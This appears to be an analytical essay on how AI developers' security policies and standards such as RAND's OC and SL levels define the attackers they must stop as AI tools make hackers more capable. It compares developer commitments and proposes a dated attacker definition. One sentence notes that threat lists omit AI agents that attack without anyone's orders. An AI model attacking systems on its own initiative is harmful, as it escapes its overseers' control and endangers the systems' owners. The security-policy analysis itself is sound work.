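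**The promise stays at the old capability.** On this reading, "non-state attackers" means attackers with the capabilities such groups had in May 2025. The developer can budget for a fixed level of protection and be held to the same standard every year. But the gang could then steal the weights without the developer breaking its promise, and anyone who took the clause at face value would feel misled.

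The frozen promise is harder to check than it sounds, because a regulator would need a record of what non-state attackers could do in May 2025. The clause included none, so the regulator and the developer would have to reconstruct one and might disagree. The regulator's testers would also have to work without any AI tools released since then.

The EU Code leans towards the reading in which commitments grow over time. Its signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice, according to a template by METR (2025). The state of the art changes, so a signatory that never updated its view of attackers would struggle to claim it had kept up. However, the definition applies to the framework as a whole, and the Code leaves each signatory to specify its own attackers. OpenAI's public summary under the Code describes no outside attacker, although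 the full version may.

Google DeepMind says it may choose specific protections when a model reaches a dangerous capability, "informed by the threat landscape at that time". The protections would then reflect how strong attackers are at that point, which is more useful than how strong they were when the policy was written. But the company doesn't commit to revisiting that choice if attackers improve afterwards.

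Google DeepMind can also accept a lower level of security than it recommends if its protections match those on other developers' comparable models. A regulator applying that test could find the company compliant because its rivals were equally vulnerable. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the framework's stronger protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, but criticises its continued reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

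### Which attackers the promise leaves out

Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, ASL-3 security was supposed to stop hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The policy excluded states that target the company specifically and roughly ten non-state groups that had state-level resources or backing and could build new attacks from zero-days.

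That month, Anthropic widened its exclusions from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders, and called the revision minor.

Excluding about ten non-state groups makes the two readings harder to apply. If AI gives fifty more gangs the ability to build zero-day attacks, they remain in scope as long as they lack state-level resources, so the promise expands to cover those attacks. But a developer might argue that a gang with a powerful AI model has state-level resources. That would put the gang out of scope, and the promise would narrow as attackers improved.

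Anthropic excluded these groups because it expected testing to confirm that the model wouldn't add much to the harm they could already do. That was plausible while an organisation that could hack like a state usually had a state's scientists too. But a gang that hacks at that level by paying for an AI service has no weapons programme, so a stolen model could help it a great deal.

Google DeepMind relies on the other half of the same assumption. It argues that the actors a model would help most with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons are unlikely to be strong enough to steal it. In April 2026 it raised the recommended protection for these models from level 2 to "2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. This leaves some room for error if those actors grow stronger.

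Together, the two companies' arguments assume that no attacker both needs a dangerous model and is able to steal it. The attacker who broke into nine Mexican agencies weakens the assumption that people who need such a model lack the ability to steal it, because one person with modest resources seems to have done an OC3 team's work. But nobody in the published cases has stolen a developer's weights, and the criminal who tried more than a dozen times to reach an unreleased Claude model failed each time.

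### What developers say in reply

In February 2026, Anthropic dealt with the problem by separating its own plans from its recommendations to the industry. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, it commits to keeping its ASL-3 protections or replacing them with equally strong ones. Because this commitment is about measures, improvements in attackers can't break it. The recommendation, which is about attackers, is that developers should be able to argue convincingly that theft of the weights won't make individuals or small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this too, but says it can't guarantee it because of "continually adaptive attackers".

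This is more candid than the May 2025 clause, but it is weaker because outsiders can now hold the company to its measures but not to the result. For future models, Anthropic has also stopped listing required controls, which it found "overly rigid", and instead specifies the argument a developer should make and the kinds of attacker it should cover. Without a fixed list of controls, the description of the attacker matters more than before.

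Anthropic plans to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, which gives it regular chances to reassess attackers. But the roughly annual outside compliance review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that every report came out on time without assessing whether a gang could steal the weights.

Anthropic's main reply about states is that no company can stop them alone. In the post announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible. The new policy also proposes a different kind of exclusion, under which developers who joined a credible safety regime wouldn't need to treat one another as threats to their weights. This exclusion depends on what an actor has agreed to rather than how strong it is, which is reasonable to the extent that an actor's type still indicates its intent.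 But governments that sign agreements still spy on each other. The US nuclear rule that exempts reactor owners from stopping enemy states at least leaves those attackers to the government, whereas Anthropic's policy doesn't make anyone responsible for the attackers it excludes.

Google DeepMind accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that is very good at cyber attacks, but says that stronger security is "likely not warranted". It argues that automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage, and that tighter security would slow innovation. Readers can at least see which threat the company has decided not to defend against and why. The weak point in its reasoning is the forecast that defenders would adapt in time after a theft.

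OpenAI has been more explicit about AI-assisted attackers outside its Preparedness Framework than in it. In *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI said that malicious actors were using AI to "scale attacks, lower barriers to entry, and increase sophistication". The framework requires OpenAI to review its security threat models regularly as threats evolve. In effect, its security commitments expand as attackers become more capable, but OpenAI updates the threat models in private, so outsiders can't tell which attacker it currently plans for.

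OpenAI may soon change its framework. It wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it has specified security controls for that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced work on stronger monitoring, alignment and containment. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company was preparing a new version of the framework. That version would fill the main gap in the old one if it described how strong a thief OpenAI expects.

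The industry accepts that attackers are changing. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) tells developers to keep updating their threat models as attackers adopt AI. It also observes that the thresholds developers use to decide when a model needs stronger protection mostly concern how much the model helps unskilled people, and generally don't cover highly skilled, well-resourced groups. A developer could therefore miss the point at which its model starts to help a capable gang become good enough to steal the developer's next model.

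Thiergart and colleagues face a different problem, because they specify an attacker, OC5, that a company may be unable to stop. They leave open whether private vetting of staff can ever be good enough, or whether developers would need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. Developers and the government can argue about this because both know which attacker they are discussing.

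## What should a capability-based definition hold fixed as AI improves?

RAND's OC2 class covers attacks comparable to the work of one person who is broadly capable in information security, has several weeks and spends up to $10,000. In 2024 that described a fairly definite amount of work. Such a person can now rent a model that writes and tests programs overnight, and the definition doesn't specify whether to count that help. If it counts, OC2 attacks are much stronger than they were in 2024. Otherwise they are as strong as before, but many amateurs can now carry them out.

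A fixed budget doesn't determine an attacker's capability, because it leaves out what existing tools cost to develop. An attacker can download an open-weight model for free, however much its developer spent on training it.

Two analysts can therefore use "OC2" for attackers of quite different strength. Zhang describes the same problem in tests of AI models. When two laboratories assume different attackers without saying which, they measure a model's added risk from different starting points, so nobody can compare their results.

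### Three things a definition could fix

A definition can hold the attacker's resources, capability or type constant. Each choice leaves the defender with something different to keep measuring.

| What stays fixed | What changes as AI improves | What the defender must re-measure | Who would probably notice an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources: one professional, several weeks, $10,000, and whatever tools are available now | The threat at each level grows | What that person can do, and so which protections the level needs | The defender's own testers, if they use current tools |
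| Capability: what that person could do with 2024 tools | More people reach each level | How many attackers can do it, and so which level to choose | Investigators and AI companies that see many attacks |
| Actor type, such as "criminals" | The threat grows and more people reach it | Who belongs to the type, what they can do and how often they attack | Perhaps nobody before a theft |

A company that defines its adversary by fixed resources can check its security claim by hiring a tester who fits the description and supplying the money, time and current tools. If the tester gets in, the company learns that its protections are out of date before a thief does. But the claim can become false without any change at the company, so the company has to repeat the test whenever tools improve much, and it will probably have to spend more each time.

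Testing one attacker also says nothing about how many will come. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* keeps attackers in fixed classes and estimates how much AI raises the number of attacks, using a ratio it calls volume uplift:

volume uplift = (attackers × attempts each, with AI) ÷ (attackers × attempts each, without AI)

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 attackers each make four attempts a year, and that with AI, 120 attackers each make 20. Attempts rise sixfold, from 400 to 2,400, even if no single attempt is any better. The SaferAI team estimated the largest rises in volume for OC1 phishing and OC2 data theft.

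Holding the capability fixed suits a long contract or a public commitment, because protections that stopped the 2024 attack will still stop it. But the company will keep passing its own tests while dangerous attackers multiply, since testers limited to 2024 tools find nothing new. It has to rely on people who see many attacks to warn it. The 2024 toolset is also hard to recreate. Developers retire old closed models, although anyone who kept a copy of a 2024 open-weight model can still run it, and testers can't forget what they have learned since.

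The Defense Science Board's tiers hold capability fixed without mentioning tools, so they don't need to specify a date. However, they don't distinguish flaws that are easy to find from flaws that are hard to find.

If the definition fixes the actor type, an auditor can confirm that the company still lists criminals in its threat model and miss that AI has made them more capable. Even a theft by criminals may not expose the error if the company wrongly blames a state.

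RAND's scale sets fixed resources for its lower classes, but OC5 mixes fixed and relative criteria. It gives numbers for people and budget, but defines expertise as "years ahead" of the public state of the art. If AI speeds up public research, an institution's lead could shrink from five years to two even though it had lost no knowledge. Analysts would then have to decide whether its operations still counted as OC5. Thiergart and colleagues adopted the same wording, so their standard has the same problem.

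### One attacker on five scales

Suppose a woman who is broadly capable in information security spends three weeks and $10,000 attacking a factory. She has no prior access. She uses a commercial AI subscription and an open-weight model running on rented computers to find a previously unknown flaw in the device that connects the factory to the internet, and she gets in through that flaw. Without AI, the same attack would have taken an expert three months.

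One column of the table grades her on the assumption that any attacker now has her tools, and the other compares her with attackers who lack them. The grades are estimates based on each scale's wording.

| Scale | Taking her tools for granted | Compared with attackers who lack them | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's operational capacity | OC2 | OC3 | Her resources match OC2, but finding, building and using such an exploit in three weeks was probably beyond an OC2 professional in 2024 |
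| Defense Science Board | Tier III | Tier III | She used a newly discovered vulnerability |
| NIST capability | Low | Moderate | Her money and opportunities are limited, but the expertise behind the attack used to be uncommon |
| Common Criteria | 7 points (basic) | 16 points (moderate) | Three weeks (4) and a proficient attacker (3), against three months (10) and an expert (6) |
| IEC 62443 | Level 2 | Level 3 | She has low resources and generic skills, but her means were once sophisticated |

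Four of the five grades depend on whether the assessor treats AI as part of the baseline. The Defense Science Board's tier stays the same, because the flaw is new whether a person or an AI model found it. But an assessor who counted the model as somebody else's tool would put her in Tier I.

A low Common Criteria score means that the device is easy to attack, so "basic" doesn't contradict Tier III, although the wording makes this look like the largest disagreement. At seven points, the device fails every level of vulnerability analysis. A laboratory that tested it without AI could have scored the same attack at 16 and passed the device at VAN.3. The owner would then have bought a certified product that one person could defeat in three weeks.

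The scales are also based on different resources. If she had $500,000 instead of $10,000, RAND's budgets would suggest OC3, and a NIST assessor might raise her capability. But if she still attacked in the same way, her Common Criteria score and Defense Science Board tier would not change. A staff login would matter a great deal to the factory, but it would change neither her tier nor the effort needed to break the device.

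The first column gives the factory's owner a better idea of how many people could carry out the attack, since anyone with the attacker's modest resources might be able to. The second is a better guide to the protections needed, because a 2024 list of measures that was adequate for OC2 may not stop this attacker.

### The case for keeping actor labels

An attacker's type helps a defender predict things that skill and money don't. An extortion gang wants to be paid and will usually leave for an easier victim. An intelligence service may want one company's secrets and wait years for them, while holding back methods that would expose it. Deterrence also depends on who the attacker is, which is why the Defense Science Board expected it to work on states but not on terrorists.

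Governments also need to know who an adversary is, because they prosecute people and sanction people, companies and agencies. They can't sanction "an OC3 operation". Defenders also exchange intelligence about named groups. Zhang notes that STIX, a standard format for sharing this intelligence, has a field with twelve types of threat actor, including criminal, hacker and terrorist.

The most practical objection to capability-based definitions is that defenders can't observe an attacker's budget. After an intrusion, investigators can examine the malware and servers but not the attacker's payroll. The public figures that RAND collected on state spending are mostly national totals, which can't be used to work out the cost of one operation. The US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, and estimates for North Korea run from about $400 million to $800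 million.

Time is nearly as hard to observe. Zhang uses data from the security company Mandiant, whose investigations found that intruders spent a median of 14 days inside a network in 2025 before anyone detected them. That figure excludes the time attackers spent preparing before they got in. This work may leave few traces or none, so a two-week intrusion could follow two days of preparation or two years.

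These are good reasons to keep actor labels for some purposes. They are weaker reasons to put the labels in a security requirement.

A company can build defenses against an attacker with a stated budget without knowing any real attacker's budget, because it only has to control its testers' budget. US nuclear plants, for example, test against a written attacker profile whose numbers don't describe any particular group. The company does need some idea of real attackers to choose a level, and the lack of evidence is a problem there. But an analyst who identifies the likely attacker as a criminal gang and infers its budget and skills from that is also guessing, and AI has made the guess about skills less reliable.

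Intent is harder to do without. The founder of Nebulock argues in *Two Dudes and a GPU* that an intruder's techniques increasingly reflect what is easy to obtain, and that behaviour is a better guide to what the intruder wants. One of his examples is a service account that starts querying customer records at two in the morning, having never touched the company's data warehouse before. He has an interest in this view, because he started his company to detect attacks this way. His method also works only once someone is inside, so it can't help an architect choose defences in advance. For that job, actor type remains the most convenient guide to intent.

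Sanctions and prosecutions require identifying the attacker after an attack, but a security requirement has to work before anyone knows who will attack. People who share threat intelligence also don't have to infer an actor's skill from its type, because the STIX format records sophistication in a separate field with seven levels.

Guru and colleagues offer some evidence that analysts can also rank attackers without first deciding who is an expert. When they removed technical skill from their risk score for the 832 banned accounts, the six riskiest accounts stayed in the same order and the full ranking barely changed (rank correlation 0.96). Some of this agreement was expected, since skill was only one element of a 35-point component. The result also concerns risk to other people, judged from accounts that Anthropic caught, and not the chance of breaking into a particular system.

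A requirement that lists only criminals, insiders and states also leaves out AI agents that attack without anyone's orders.

### A combined definition

A definition could keep the useful part of each approach by stating capability, tools and access separately and using the actor type only to judge intent and likelihood. The entries below are invented examples for a company that expects extortion. Published schemes already contain most of these parts, but this combination is an untested suggestion.

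| Part | Example entry | Published precedent |
|---|---|---|
| People, time and money | One person broadly capable in information security, three weeks, $10,000 in all | RAND's OC2 |
| Dated toolset | Any AI model or security tool that the public could buy or download on 1 October 2026 | OpenAI's biological threshold, which compares a model's help with the tools of 2021 |
| AI compute budget | Up to $5,000 of the $10,000, at that day's prices | Magic's 2024 policy, which gave its imagined attacker $1 million of computing |
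| Access at the start | One ordinary employee's login | The US nuclear rule, which lists inside help separately |
| Actor type, for intent and likelihood only | Extortion gangs, which make many attempts and leave if the work takes too long | STIX, which separates type from sophistication |

Zhang's taxonomy is probably the closest published match to the whole definition, because it describes attackers by six graded attributes and not by identity. One attribute is how well someone can use AI, graded from typing requests into an ordinary interface up to altering a model's weights and beyond. The woman who attacked the factory would be in the second grade for that attribute, because she runs her own model. She would be in the lowest grade for organisation, the $1,000 to $50,000 grade for money, and the one-week to one-month grade for time.

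All these grades would stay the same however much the attacker's models improved. That is reasonable in a scheme for testing one model, because the tester knows which model the attacker has. A company guarding its weights has to expect attackers to use any model on the market, so it needs to add the date to its grades.

The date works like the year in "2024 dollars". Suppose, again with invented results, that testers attack a system 20 times with the tools of October 2024 and 20 times with the tools of October 2026. None of the first 20 attempts succeeds, and six of the second 20 do. The company can report that the system seems to stop OC2 attackers with the older tools but fails about 30 per cent of the time against those with the newer ones. If it reported only "OC2", without a date, it would have to choose one result or average the two.

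Zhang counts AI computing as part of the attacker's budget, placing consumer access to a model in the lowest grade, under $1,000, and a dedicated cluster of AI chips in the grade from $50,000 to $1 million. Listing compute separately makes the definition longer, but it stops a tester from choosing a convenient split between compute and other spending. With a $10,000 budget, someone who spends $9,000 on model runs can make far more attempts than someone who spends $500. Zhang cites AISI's finding that larger budgets raise success rates and argues that earlier tests systematically underestimated attackers because their budgets were small.

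The compute line also needs a date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, reaching the same performance takes one-eighth as much computing after two years. The figure measures efficiency in AI development, not hacking, so it is only a rough guide, but it shows why "$5,000 of computing" without a year is no more definite than "moderate resources".

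The toolset line also has to account for safeguards and stolen access. Attackers have already used stolen access to commercial models, and open-weight models come without a developer's controls. A cautious company would therefore assume that attackers can get any model ordinary customers can, and that safeguards are only partly effective. It could leave models that developers offer only to a few selected customers for a higher adversary level.

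The last line changes independently of the others. If gangs become more skilled, the company updates what it tests against and keeps its estimate of their motives. If gangs lose interest in its industry, it lowers the expected number of attempts and keeps the same test. A company that had written only "secure against extortion gangs" would have to work out which of the two had happened.

### What the combined definition would cost

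Dating the toolset makes the definition more complex, because each new date adds another 15 combinations of class and access. A company could publish one combination in a short form, such as "OC2, October 2026 tools, employee login". Zhang defends using six attributes on the grounds that people can keep that many things in mind at once, although his scheme has 29 grades in all.

People will also tend to shorten the dated label, as they already do with RAND's definitions, and may well go back to writing "OC2".

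A more serious drawback is the loss of a common vocabulary, which was one of RAND's main reasons for defining the classes. If every company chose its own toolset date, "SL3" could come to mean several things just as standards bodies are starting to use it. NIST (2026) listed talks on a "RAND SL3 Standard", on the SL5 draft and on a framework from CAISI for a security standard in its agenda for a workshop on the security of AI data centres, though talks are a long way from an adopted standard.

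Zhang reports that correlations between six agencies' ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance records range from only 0.38 to 0.71. Differences in which attributes the agencies chose to include account for 38 per cent of the disagreement. A definition with five lines to fill in is open to the same kind of disagreement.

One body could avoid much of this by publishing a single toolset each year for everyone to cite. In the US, CAISI is a plausible candidate because it already tests models. It would still have to settle awkward cases, such as a model released in only some countries. Developers might also lobby to keep their products off a list of attackers' tools.

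The definition also depends on contested measurements. It requires measuring what one professional with the tools of October 2026 can do, and expert studies are slow. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their scores fourteen months after their main workshop. If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, it would grow about eightfold over those fourteen months. The scores would then describe a much weaker toolset than the one attackers were using by the time they were published.

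Automated tests on simulated networks are quicker, but most lack defenders, and a model's result depends on how well the testers set it up. Hiring human testers is more realistic but gives few data points. In the invented example, the 20 failures with the older tools don't prove that the system was safe. If the true chance of success were 14 per cent, 20 attempts would still all fail about one time in twenty.

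Putting a date on the definition helps least with protections that take years to build. Thiergart and colleagues want AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A developer designing a data centre now needs to know what attackers will have in 2029, and it can't learn that from a list of current tools. It can either forecast attackers' capabilities or assume, for every design decision, that their software skill is effectively unlimited.

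Some protections don't require a forecast of AI progress because they don't depend on the attacker's tools. The SL5 draft requires a physical cap on how fast data can leave the isolated network that holds the weights, so that a thief can't get them out quickly even after defeating the other defences. If the cap were one megabyte per second, for example, copying two terabytes would take about 23 days. A better AI model might help the thief hide for that long, or compress the weights so there is less to copy, but it can't make the connection faster.
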